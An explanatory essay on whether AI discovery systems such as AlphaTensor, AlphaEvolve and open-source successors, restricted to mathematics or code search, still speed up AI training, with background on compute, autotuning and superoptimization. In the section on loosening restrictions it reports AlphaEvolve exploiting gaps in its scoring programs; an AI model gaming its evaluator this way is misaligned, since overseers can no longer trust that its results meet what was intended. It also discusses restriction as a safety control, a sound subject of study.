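# Mathematics and algorithm-discovery systems that speed up AI training

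## The question and the ideas it rests on

Discovery systems are AI programs that propose candidate algorithms or mathematical objects, score them automatically and build on the best. Google DeepMind developed the best-known ones: AlphaTensor, which looks only for ways to multiply matrices; FunSearch, which writes short programs that construct mathematical objects; and AlphaEvolve, which rewrites whole files of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system had found a better way to organize one matrix calculation, and that this cut the training time of Gemini, Google's large language model, by 1%. Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so the system helped speed up the training of the model it runs on.

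AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. This result in pure geometry came from the same general method as the Gemini training gain, with a different problem and scoring program. Some people who work on AI safety would like powerful systems that stay inside one domain, such as mathematics, and do nothing to advance AI itself. The training gain makes it an open question whether anyone can build and run such a system. The question already matters in practice because AlphaEvolve has become a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

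### What training consists of

A computer stores a neural network as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, most of them arranged in rectangular tables (matrices). To run a language model on a text, the computer turns the text into another matrix, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplies it by one weight matrix after another, with some steps in between that take little computation. During training, the program also measures how wrong the network's predictions were, works backwards through the same matrices to find how the error depends on each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats the whole procedure with the next batch of text.

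The cost is easy to count. If one matrix has N rows and P columns and the other has P rows and M columns, their product has N × M entries, and each entry takes P multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes about 2NPM operations. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, carries this count through a training step. The forward pass needs one such product per weight matrix. The backward pass needs two of the same size, one to find the correction to the weights and one to hand the error on to the layer before. That makes 6NPM in all. Since N is the number of tokens and P × M the number of weights in the matrix, the rule of thumb for a whole training run is

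training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule leaves out part of the attention step, in which the model relates each token to the others. That part also consists mostly of matrix products, and in a large model it needs more operations than the rest only when the texts are about 64,000 tokens or longer.

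An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic. The common kinds are the GPU and Google's TPU. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a TPU as a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. A full installation of 8,960 v5p-generation TPUs can perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, the run described above would take 18 days.

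In practice it would take longer, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A v5p chip can do roughly 460 trillion operations a second but can move only about 2.8 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. To use its full arithmetic capacity, it must perform at least 160 or so operations for every byte it moves. Large matrix products can reach that ratio, because doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. According to the textbook, this is a large part of why designers build networks out of matrix products.

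How close a chip comes to its top speed depends on its kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix product, on an accelerator. Among other things, a kernel sets the size of the matrix blocks the chip fetches and the order in which it fetches them. Two kernels can compute the same product, but one may take much longer. AlphaEvolve contributed to Gemini by finding a better rule for choosing block sizes, which left the network's mathematics unchanged.

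One more term is needed to compare gains of different kinds. Compute is the field's word for computing capacity, usually counted in operations. Effective compute is that capacity multiplied by the efficiency with which hardware and algorithms use it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a simple version, in which a single algorithmic multiplier converts training compute into effective compute. With the efficiency of the hardware written out separately, it becomes

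effective compute = (chips × top speed × time) × (share of top speed reached) × (algorithmic multiplier).

A company can raise the first factor by buying chips and the last by finding training methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. Better kernels raise the middle one, which is easy to overlook because the usual accounts of progress have no obvious place for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, distinguishes the operations that a dollar buys from the performance that each operation yields. A faster kernel fits neither category well, because it leaves the number of operations unchanged and lets chips that have already been bought perform more of them per second. In the Gemini case, a run that would have taken 100 days takes 99, so the same chips deliver about 1% more effective compute.

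The other factors have been growing fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. The efficiency figure is much less certain than that range suggests. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, run from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

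### Four ways to restrict a system

A restricted system is an AI system confined to one domain. The limit can be on what the system knows, the inputs and outputs it is allowed, what its evaluator rewards, or what people use it for.

Restriction by knowledge is closest to the older idea of narrow AI, which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines as AI trained for one task or a small set of tasks, with retraining needed for any new one. A chess program is an example. Strong systems of this kind have become rare. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that most of today's domain-specific models are general models with some further training, so they retain their broad knowledge.

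Michaud and colleagues also found that training on narrow data alone can fail when a hard task is built from easier ones that the data leaves out. Their networks had to compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string of bits was odd or even. The hard task covered sixteen positions and combined four easy tasks of four positions each. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also contained the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. Starting with a broad network and cutting it down also caused problems. After the researchers removed the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep, a little retraining often brought back part of the skill they wanted to remove. Extra training that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero fixed this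 in their small networks. The researchers call the task contrived, and they note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a library of text. Some skills may therefore need broad training, though others plainly do not, and nobody can yet say in general which skills need it.

One way to restrict a system is to limit its inputs and outputs without changing its knowledge. For example, a program might accept only a formal mathematical statement and return only a proof that a checker has accepted. The model inside may contain a lot of knowledge about neural networks, but the program has few ways to output it.

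The evaluator is the program that scores each candidate, for example by counting multiplications or by timing code on a chip. A discovery system keeps the candidates that score well and drops the rest, so the evaluator determines where the search goes. In AlphaEvolve the user has to supply it; Novikov and colleagues describe the human as defining "What?" and the system as working out "How?". The evaluator can restrict the search tightly, but the user can apply the same system to a different problem by changing the evaluator. In one of their mathematical examples, the evaluator checks whether a graph has some property and returns its size. In their worked illustration of the software, it scores an image classifier, so the same system can also be used for machine learning research. The system cannot take on work that needs experiments done by hand, because no program can score it.

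Restriction by use leaves the software unchanged and sets rules, through a licence, company policy or law, about who may run the system and for what purpose. The problem setter, the person or body that chooses the problem and supplies the evaluator, is then what matters. For AlphaEvolve, this was at first Google, along with mathematicians who suggested problems. In July 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced that all Google Cloud customers could use the system. They provide a starting algorithm and their goals, and AlphaEvolve searches for something better.

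### Why a safety designer might want one

Much of the case for restricted systems is about loss of control. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people might safely operate even an AI with its own goals if its abilities are narrow enough, and that limiting its actions to its domain, such as driving a car or running drug laboratory equipment, makes it safer still. They think some risk would remain, for instance because several narrow systems could collude. Michaud and colleagues add that a narrow system may lack the knowledge that helps people make weapons, that its properties may be easier to verify, and that it would lack the breadth of skills needed to act independently in the world.

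*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, proposes more specifically that researchers work on advanced systems that have no model of human beings. Their example is a system that designs a city's mass transit, and people inspect the design and approve it. If the system has no model of people, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good, because the system couldn't have optimized for approval. If the system has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, so the inspection is no longer an independent check. Such a model would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing or manipulate its operators.

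Mathematics is an obvious use for a system of this sort, though Kumar and Garrabrant see difficulties even there. Abstract problems contain some information about the people who set them, and it is unclear how anyone would use a superb theorem prover to bring about a better future.

All of this concerns what the system itself might do, not what other people do with the results. A result that makes AI training cheaper is a special case because it helps people build systems that nobody has restricted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that this can happen quickly, because developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run without having to build a factory first.

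More efficient training also weakens one of the main tools governments might use. Proposals to govern AI through compute rely on the most capable models needing very large numbers of chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. *The Closing Window* describes two ways efficiency gains undermine this approach. Inspectors have to keep lowering the amount of training that counts as dangerous on the clusters they already monitor. Dangerous training also becomes possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and if a single consumer GPU were ever enough, the approach would probably stop working.

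Another worry is that a system that knows only mathematics would be of little help in working out whether an AI system deceives people or serves them well, since that requires knowing something about people. If it speeds up AI at all, it would therefore mostly make AI more capable and do very little to make it safe. So someone who restricts a system for safety's sake also has reason to want its results not to bring unrestricted systems closer. Someone who thinks AI should advance as fast as possible has no such reason, and the rest of the argument does not apply to them.

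### The argument under test

Four premises make up the case that a system confined to mathematics or code search will not contribute to AI progress:

1. A system with no knowledge of machine learning cannot improve machine learning.
2. If it can, the gains are too small to matter.
3. People can recognize the problems whose solutions would help AI, and refuse them.
4. Those who set the problems will decline to pose the ones that would help AI.

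The conclusion does not need all four premises. Premise 1 would be enough by itself, since a system that cannot help AI development needs no supervision on that account. If premise 1 is false, the conclusion can still rest on premise 2, that the help is too small to change how soon anyone builds a more dangerous model. Whether premise 2 holds depends on how large an effect counts as mattering. Saving one percent of a single training run has a smaller effect than saving another one percent every few months, or saving one percent for every developer at once.

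If both fail, someone has to control which problems get solved. Under premise 3, the system's operator does this by reviewing each problem and its evaluator and rejecting some. This can work even against a customer who badly wants faster AI training, as long as the operator can tell what the problem is for. Premise 4 relies on the people who set the problems. They usually know what they want the answer for, so nobody has to detect the purpose, but they must be willing to go without the answer.

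The Gemini result does not show which of these premises is correct. The language model inside AlphaEvolve knows a good deal about machine learning, so the result does not test premise 1, and Google posed the problem because it wanted Gemini to train faster.

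## How the discovery systems work and how restricted each one is

AlphaEvolve was the last of four discovery systems that Google DeepMind published between 2022 and 2025. Two of its predecessors, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, started without any known algorithms, so they are better evidence about whether a system needs knowledge of machine learning to help AI development.

### AlphaTensor

The product of two 2 × 2 matrices has four entries, each the sum of two products, so the textbook method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme that takes seven. It adds and subtracts entries within each matrix, multiplies the resulting sums with one another, and combines the seven products into the four entries of the answer. Any scheme of this type comes down to three lists of numbers for each multiplication. The lists u and v give the combination of entries to take from each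 matrix, and w gives the share of the product that goes to each entry of the answer:

m = (u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + …) × (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …), and entry cₖ of the answer receives wₖ × m.

AlphaTensor searches for such lists using a three-dimensional table of numbers called the multiplication tensor. The entry at position (i, j, k) is 1 if aᵢ × bⱼ is a term in the sum for cₖ, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the table measures 4 × 4 × 4 and contains eight 1s. Each triple of lists also defines a table of this size, called a rank-one table, with uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ at position (i, j, k). If several rank-one tables add up to the multiplication tensor, their triples form a correct scheme, with one multiplication per triple.

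In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for these triples into a single-player game, played by AlphaTensor. The game starts from the multiplication tensor. On each move, AlphaTensor chooses three lists, with entries from a small set such as −2 to 2, and subtracts their rank-one table from what remains of the tensor. The game ends when only zeros remain, and the moves made then form a scheme that is certain to be correct. AlphaTensor loses one point per move. If it reaches the move limit first, it loses further points based on an upper estimate of how many more moves the remainder would need. Most of the interesting sizes allow more than 10¹² moves at each turn, compared with a few hundred in Go.

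No program can try them all, so AlphaTensor uses the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi. A neural network looks at the current tensor, suggests a sample of promising moves and estimates the final score. A tree search then follows many possible continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried, and picks its next move from those that did best in the search. The network trains on the finished games, which improves the next round of searches.

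The network also learned from puzzles with known answers. Breaking a tensor into rank-one tables is very hard, but building a tensor from such tables only takes addition, so Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million puzzles by choosing triples at random and adding up their tables. Training on both the puzzles and AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone, although random tensors have different properties from the ones that describe matrix multiplication. One network learned all matrix sizes up to five at once, in about a week, and matched or beat the best known scheme for each.

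In one experiment, the researchers changed AlphaTensor's score to favor schemes that ran quickly on a particular chip. Whenever it completed a correct scheme for 4 × 4 blocks, they ran the scheme on a GPU or a TPU with 8,192 × 8,192 matrices and subtracted points in proportion to the running time. The network found schemes that suited the chip without receiving a description of it, and a scheme tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Some of these schemes needed more additions than Strassen's method but ran faster, because the compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip) could merge the additions efficiently.

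AlphaTensor is evidence that a system can improve machine learning without any knowledge of it. It had no built-in knowledge of neural networks or chips, but it produced code tailored to the chips that train neural networks. It could do this because people had chosen the operation, built the software that turned each scheme into a runnable program, and provided a way to time it.

### AlphaDev

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, applied the same kind of tree search to ordinary computer code. Their system, AlphaDev, builds a program by adding one assembly instruction per move. These instructions are a processor's elementary steps, such as copying a number from memory or comparing two numbers. The neural network takes as input the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on some test inputs. AlphaDev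 earns points for correct outputs and loses them for a long program or, in some experiments, for a slow one.

AlphaDev's main task was to sort a handful of numbers. It found a routine of 17 instructions for three numbers, compared with 18 in the best human version, and one of 42 for five numbers, compared with 46. For four numbers, it matched the human version's 28. One saving came from removing a redundant comparison. At one point the standard routine takes the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so taking the smaller of A and B gives the same result.

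Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines like AlphaDev's. The researchers translated AlphaDev's versions into C++, and the maintainers of a standard C++ library accepted them. This was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five elements and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

AlphaDev can work on problems other than sorting. Given different tests, it also produced a routine that decodes a compact number format used in Google's data files, roughly three times as fast as the human-written version. The tests determine what the program is for, but AlphaDev can only write programs of a few dozen basic instructions for an ordinary processor.

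To measure how much AlphaDev's neural network added, Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with an older technique that changes a program at random and usually keeps the changes that improve its score. This random search failed to find the best routines when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a nearly optimal routine, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length sorts and needed less computation. AlphaDev did better on routines that must handle lists of varying length, and it examined at most 12 million programs, while the random search examined as many as 31 trillion.

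### FunSearch

FunSearch was the first of the four to use a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, gave it a program in which everything was fixed except one short function, plus an evaluator that ran the program and scored the result. FunSearch prompts a code-writing model with two earlier versions of the function, in order of score, to get the next version. It discards versions that crash or run too long and stores the rest with their scores in separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single approach.

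The best-known result concerns cap sets. In n dimensions, a cap set is a collection of points whose n coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. The fixed part of the FunSearch program added points one at a time, skipping any that would complete a line, and the function being searched for set the order in which points were tried. In eight dimensions, this led to a cap set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

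People did part of the work on a related result. FunSearch had written a function that builds large cap sets from smaller ones, and researchers reading the code noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They then limited FunSearch's search to objects with this symmetry. This raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

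FunSearch also found a rule for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one by one and each must go into a bin straight away. A common rule is to choose the fullest bin in which the item still fits. FunSearch's rule did so only when the fit was very tight and otherwise left a more useful amount of space. In a test with 100,000 items, the common rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's used 0.03% more. The gap was narrower on a standard set of small problems, where the common rule used 5.81% more and FunSearch's used 5.30% more. AlphaEvolve later found a rule for a problem of the same form, assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers.

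FunSearch used a model trained on a large amount of code, possibly including machine learning code, so it did not start from nothing as AlphaTensor had. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of what the problem was about and mainly supplied varied, valid programs that occasionally contained an interesting idea. Their results did not depend much on which code model they used. FunSearch is therefore a useful intermediate case, since it started with a trained model but seems to have relied mostly on that model's ability to write working programs.

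### AlphaEvolve

To use Novikov and colleagues' AlphaEvolve, the user marks the parts of a code file that the system may change, provides a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and writes an evaluator to score programs. The system then repeats a cycle. It takes a program from its database to improve, along with several others for inspiration, and combines them in a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or a research paper. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, scores the new program and stores it.

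The 2025 version used two models to write programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. Scoring starts with tests that need little compute and moves on to more demanding ones, and a program that does badly early on goes no further. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. The database keeps good programs of different kinds as well as the current best, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later.

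FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines of Python, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from the language model, where FunSearch needed millions. Because it has fewer candidates to test, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on each one, while FunSearch had a limit of about 20 minutes on a single processor. AlphaEvolve can also run the tests on accelerators. This difference matters most for AI, because an evaluator can time a kernel on a real TPU or train a neural network and measure how well it performs.

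Even AlphaEvolve's mathematics drew on machine learning. To find matrix multiplication schemes, Novikov and colleagues started it from a program that adjusts the numbers in the lists u, v and w in small steps to reduce the error, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve smoothed the search with random noise, added a penalty for entries far from whole or half numbers, and replaced the optimizer, which sets the size of each step. It switched from Adam to a variant called AdamW, both of which are standard for training neural networks. The language model makes the same replacement in the illustration of AlphaEvolve improving an image classifier. A model without this knowledge of machine learning might have done worse at the mathematics too, so restricting that knowledge could make a system less useful even to someone who only wants theorems and constructions.

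Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and on packing spheres around a central one. Results got worse when the system always started from the original program, when the prompt left out background, and, on matrix multiplication, when the system used only a small language model. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and examines the choice of model more closely. On a fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two sometimes worked better than using the expensive model alone, perhaps because the weaker model suggested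 different approaches. A stronger model therefore helps AlphaEvolve, most of all on hard problems, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

### How the restrictions loosened

The table rates the four systems on the four kinds of restriction. The column on use shows who has been able to set the problems.

| System | Knowledge | Inputs and outputs | Evaluator | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
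| AlphaTensor | Tight: learns from its own games and random puzzles | Tight: a tensor in, lists of small numbers out | Tight when it counts multiplications, looser when it times code | Tight: DeepMind's researchers |
| AlphaDev | Tight: learns from scratch | Fairly tight: short assembly programs | Moderate: any short routine that tests can check | Tight: DeepMind's researchers |
| FunSearch | Moderate: a model trained mainly on code | Moderate: one short function in a fixed program | Moderate: any score an ordinary processor can compute in minutes | Moderate: code for its components is public |
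| AlphaEvolve | Loose: a general language model | Loose: hundreds of lines in any language | Loose: anything a program can score, including a trained network | Loose: any Google Cloud customer since July 2026 |

The systems became more powerful as they became less restricted. AlphaTensor was built only for matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve improved on its results there and could also work on chips, data centers and dozens of other mathematical problems. But several restrictions loosened at once, and the language models improved in the same years, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

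Narrowing the search often helped. FunSearch did better when people fixed most of the program in advance, and it reached higher dimensions when they limited it to symmetric objects. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve produced more general constructions when they showed it fewer examples. In these cases, a person who understood the problem narrowed the search for that problem alone. Experiments with smaller models suggest that taking knowledge away from the model, by contrast, makes hard problems harder.

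The evaluator also restricts a system less reliably than the table may suggest. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in their scoring programs. For instance, if an evaluator checked that a function was positive only at selected points, the search could find a function that was positive at those points but not between them. Designers who rely on the evaluator to keep a system within its domain therefore need it to measure exactly what they intend.

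Restrictions on use weakened further as other groups built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve, an open-source system from 2025, follows AlphaEvolve's design of an archive and several islands, and other researchers have extended it. *TurboEvolve* (2026), for example, has the language model write several different candidates in one reply, so a single bad program doesn't waste the whole request.

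*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system designed to get results from fewer attempts. Before running a new program, the system compares it with the existing ones and has a language model reject near-copies. It also learns during the search which of several language models gives the most useful edits. With 150 programs, it found a better way than AlphaEvolve's to fit 26 circles into a square. The researchers tried it on four kinds of problem, two of them in AI development. In one, it designed a sequence of language model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. In the other, it looked for a formula for training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks and need a way to spread the work evenly. Moving from circles to language model training required a new starting program and a new evaluator.

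A discovery system doesn't need one of the strongest models either. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, ran their open-source system with a model of about 30 billion parameters that anyone can download. It beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on two circle-packing problems, at roughly a tenth of the cost of using a set of leading commercial models. Their best runs matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems, but AlphaEvolve kept a clear lead on two inequalities. If Google limited AlphaEvolve to approved problems, customers could still work on many of the unapproved ones with free software.

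### What AlphaEvolve's results can show

A gain from AlphaEvolve shows that a search with a language model and an evaluator can solve a problem, but not which part of the system was responsible. Two studies from 2026 examined this question, both mostly with open-source systems because outsiders cannot inspect AlphaEvolve.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. One asks a language model for many programs and keeps the best. The other does this in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. With $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, the method with rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. AlphaEvolve did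 much better on the sphere problem, placing 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, while the simple methods placed 438. So elaborate search is sometimes worthwhile, but on many of these problems an ordinary language model and an evaluator were enough to get comparable results.

Human input mattered a great deal. ShinkaEvolve found a known circle packing in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, and in one of three without them. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and every other method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all the methods they ran reached 0.3482. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that a better construction was possible for their finite geometry problem, without saying how to build it, and the system quickly came close and eventually matched it. Some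 of the knowledge that seems to come from the system therefore came from the people who set the problem, and they could give the same help to a system with a less knowledgeable model.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits that four open-source systems made across 121 runs. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of some runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for finding good settings in few trials. With 24 trials per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases.

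Bayesian optimization needs no knowledge of machine learning, so this is some evidence that a restricted system could achieve part of what these systems do. But the test wasn't clean, because one language model had written the programs and another had chosen which numbers to tune and within what limits. Edits to a program's structure were rarer than changes to settings but more likely to improve the score, and a model's knowledge seems most likely to matter for these structural edits.

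A direct test would be to run the same search with an ordinary model and with a model trained without any text about machine learning, then compare their results on AI problems. None of these studies did this. The runs with smaller models are no substitute, because small general models are also trained on text about neural networks. The experiments on narrow AI suggest that removing this knowledge from a trained model is hard.

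Users also have less reason to want such a model than they once did. Georgiev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was good at finding constructions within reach of existing mathematics, but probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight. By late 2026, general models were producing leading mathematical results without a specialized search system around them. Anyone who wants the strongest available system for mathematics will therefore start with a model that has knowledge of machine learning, and will have to restrict its inputs and outputs, its evaluator or its use.

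For AI development, the most informative cases are those in which a system needed very little knowledge. AlphaTensor's timing experiment is one. The results on tuning suggest there are many more, wherever a program has numbers to adjust and a quick way to measure the effect. The block sizes in Gemini's kernels are such numbers, and Novikov and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally used automatic search to find good ones.

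## Autotuning and superoptimization: speeding up computing without knowledge of AI

Engineers call this kind of search autotuning. They have used it for decades, along with a more ambitious related method called superoptimization. Early tools of both kinds contained nothing about neural networks, so they are a cleaner test than AlphaEvolve of premise 1 (that a system with no knowledge of machine learning cannot improve it).

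### Settings and programs

Autotuning is an automatic search for the settings, such as block sizes, that make a program run fastest on given hardware. A person writes the program but leaves these settings open, and the autotuner tries different values, times each version and keeps the fastest. Superoptimization is a search for a faster program that computes the same result as an existing one. A person supplies a working program, and the superoptimizer assembles new ones from basic operations.

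Autotuners and superoptimizers differ most in how they ensure correctness. An autotuner's versions are correct by construction, so it only has to time them. For example, a matrix multiplication program adds up the same products whether it cuts a matrix into blocks of 16 or of 32. Most of the programs a superoptimizer assembles are wrong, so it has to find and reject them. It can run each candidate on test inputs and compare the outputs with the original program's, which is fast but may let a wrong program through. It can also use a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to prove that the candidate and the original agree on every possible input, which is slow.

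Many superoptimizers therefore use both tests and a solver. The computer scientist John Regehr describes one that used tests to discard unsuitable candidates quickly and a solver to verify the rest. He points out that using a solver to check existing code is much more practical than using one to generate good code.

### Choosing a block size

Matrix multiplication shows why it is useful to search over settings. A processor has a small, fast memory called a cache, which holds copies of data from a larger, slower memory. Suppose the cache holds 32 kilobytes, enough for 4,096 eight-byte numbers, and the task is to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. Each matrix contains about a million numbers, far more than the cache can hold.

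The product takes 1,024³ multiplications, or about 1.07 billion. If nothing stays in the cache, the processor has to fetch two numbers from slower memory for each of them. The remedy is to cut the matrices into square blocks with b numbers on a side and multiply block by block. Each pair of blocks contains 2b² numbers but provides work for b³ multiplications, so every number fetched gets used b times. Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000), in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, give a formula for the total, which in this case comes to

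numbers fetched = 2 × 1,024³ / b + 1,024².

The last term accounts for the entries of the result. The formula holds as long as three blocks, one from each input and one from the result, fit in the cache together.

| Side of block (b) | Space for three blocks | Fits in 32 KB? | Numbers fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 bytes | Yes | 2,149 million |
| 8 | 1.5 KB | Yes | 269 million |
| 16 | 6 KB | Yes | 135 million |
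| 32 | 24 KB | Yes | 68 million |
| 64 | 96 KB | No | Formula no longer applies |

Using blocks of 32 instead of no blocks cuts memory traffic by a factor of about 31 without changing the number of multiplications. Blocks of 64 overflow the cache, so the processor has to refetch some numbers it has just used.

According to the table, all the blocks fit in the cache if their side is at most 36, or 32 if the side must be a power of two. But Whaley and colleagues call it a common misconception that all the blocks have to fit. The cache needs to hold only one whole block, two columns of the second and a short stretch of the third. That allows blocks of up to 62, but the result must be moved in and out more often. Which size is faster depends on how the chip handles writing, how many registers (storage slots inside the processor) it has, how many operations it can overlap, and what the compiler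 does with the code. Whaley and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict the best block size from the size of the cache, and that even experts who tuned code by hand wrote several versions and timed them.

Their program ATLAS automated this. During installation, it estimates the size of the cache by timing repeated memory accesses over a smaller and smaller range. It also checks whether the chip can multiply and add in a single instruction, and estimates how many registers are available. It then generates matrix multiplication code with different block sizes and loop structures, times each version and keeps the fastest. The search takes one to two hours for each number format.

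The resulting code was usually close in speed to the libraries that chip manufacturers had tuned by hand, though ATLAS's matrix product was clearly slower on one Sun machine. ATLAS mainly saved labor, since hand-tuning for a new machine typically took specialists many months. For example, the first available compiler for a new Sun processor could use only 16 of the chip's 32 registers, and the best code ATLAS could find used about 16. After an update made the other registers available, ATLAS searched again and found faster code that used more of them, without anyone having to rewrite the library.

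Whaley and colleagues credit FFTW, which came before ATLAS, as the first tool of this kind. It computes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies and are used in many fields of science and engineering. A long transform can be broken down into shorter ones in many ways. In *FFTW*, Frigo and Johnson had their program time many of these plans on the user's machine and pick the fastest. For a transform of 1,024 numbers, the best plan was 8 × 8 × 16 on a Sun processor and 32 × 32 on an Alpha, a rival chip. To keep the search short, FFTW assumes that the fastest plan for a small transform is still the fastest when that transform is part of a larger one. This isn't strictly true, because the cache will contain different data, but it worked well in practice.

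On an IBM machine, FFTW ranged from 55% faster than IBM's own library to 12% slower, depending on the length of the transform. Frigo and Johnson also counted the arithmetic operations in each plan for a transform of 32,768 numbers, and the fastest plan was not the one with the fewest operations. Earlier programs that generated Fourier transform code had tried to minimize the operation count, but FFTW did better by measuring time directly. *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* describes a later version that was generally comparable to manufacturers' libraries on most general-purpose processors of the early 2000s.

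### Searching over whole programs

The first superoptimizer dates from 1987. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* describes a program that took a short piece of machine code and tried every possible sequence of instructions from a chosen set, in order of increasing length. It stopped at the first sequence that gave the right outputs, which was therefore the shortest.

One of its targets was the function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A compiler needed nine instructions for this, and clever programmers could manage with six. The superoptimizer found four, none of which compares anything. They make use of the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor records whether a calculation overflowed:

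1. Double the number. This pushes its sign into the carry flag.
2. Subtract a second register from itself, and subtract the flag as well. The second register now contains −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled number. This sets the flag to 1 unless the number was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the flag. The result is −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number.

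Massalin's first version checked every candidate with a complete logical comparison. It tested about 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of three instructions. The later version ran candidates on test numbers instead. For the sign function, these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. This version tested 50,000 programs a second, and Massalin checked the programs that passed by eye and never found a wrong one. The number of candidates still grew exponentially with length, so sequences of 12 instructions took several hours.

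The idea attracted little attention until *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) applied it to a widely used compiler. Sorav Bansal and Alex Aiken later built a superoptimizer that searched once and stored its findings in a database for a compiler to look up. Each database entry replaced at most six instructions with at most three.

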